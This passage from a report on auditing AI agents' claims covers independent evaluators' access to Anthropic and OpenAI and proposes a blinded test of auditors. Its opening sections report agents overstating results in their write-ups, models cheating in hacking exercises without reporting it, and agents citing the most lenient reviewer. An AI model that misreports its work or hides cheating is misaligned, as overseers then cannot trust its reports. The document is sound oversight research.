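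Agents also describe their own work too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best result reached 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, so someone who read only the write-ups would have given them too much credit.

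AISI studied cheating in hacking exercises with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five attempted it. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked", and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. An auditor who relied on the reasoning in the logs would miss some of the cheating. The tool calls are better evidence because they record what the agent did.

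An agent's account of its work can show an auditor where to look, but its statement that nobody helped should count for very little. Some agents do disclose their faults. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records of their agents' work and found no significant reward hacking. The agents' reviews of their own papers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But in their final reports, both agents cited as important context a favourable verdict on early drafts from the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

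### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Most of these steps depend on the developer's cooperation, and until recently outside evaluators had little access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

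These evaluators study the risks of the companies' models, not whether a demonstration had a helper. But an auditor looking for hidden support would need much the same access, especially to internal records and to staff for questioning. The terms of access have varied a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an older arrangement for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

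| Assessment | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its raw reasoning, through an interface; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR on Anthropic | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
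| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo may explain the limits of its work; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing internal alignment tests | Transluce publishes its findings; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

Critics consider OpenAI's version too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. An agreed scope makes hidden support especially hard to find, because an evaluator who may examine alignment tests has no reason to see the chat in which an engineer told a colleague how to rescue a failing run.

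Redaction can also prevent the public from checking evidence that the evaluator has seen. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss, and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

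That is much better than a report the company could suppress. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might have read it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine the evidence, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Companies could narrow this gap for claims about autonomy without revealing much that competitors could use. They may have good reason to protect a harness or a set of prompts, but they seldom need to hide how often people stepped in or, in general terms, what those people told the agent. An agreement with an evaluator could therefore let a company redact the harness and prompts but not the number of interventions or a general description of them. A second evaluator could also see the unredacted evidence and publish only whether they agreed with the first.

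### Testing the auditors

Nobody has yet shown how often an audit of this kind finds support that a developer is trying to hide. CAISI and the leaderboard's researchers found shortcuts in their own tests, where no one was working against them. To measure this, a referee could prepare 40 versions of an agent and give 20 of them a concealed support, such as a person behind a tool, leaked answers or a specially cleaned database. Auditors who didn't know which versions had the support would examine all 40, some with only the finished product, some with the developer's logs, and some with full control of the environment.

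If auditors found 7 of the 20 hidden supports from the logs and 18 when they controlled the environment, a buyer would know that a clean log review gives little reassurance. The test also needs the 20 versions without hidden support, because otherwise an auditor who accused every developer would get a perfect score.
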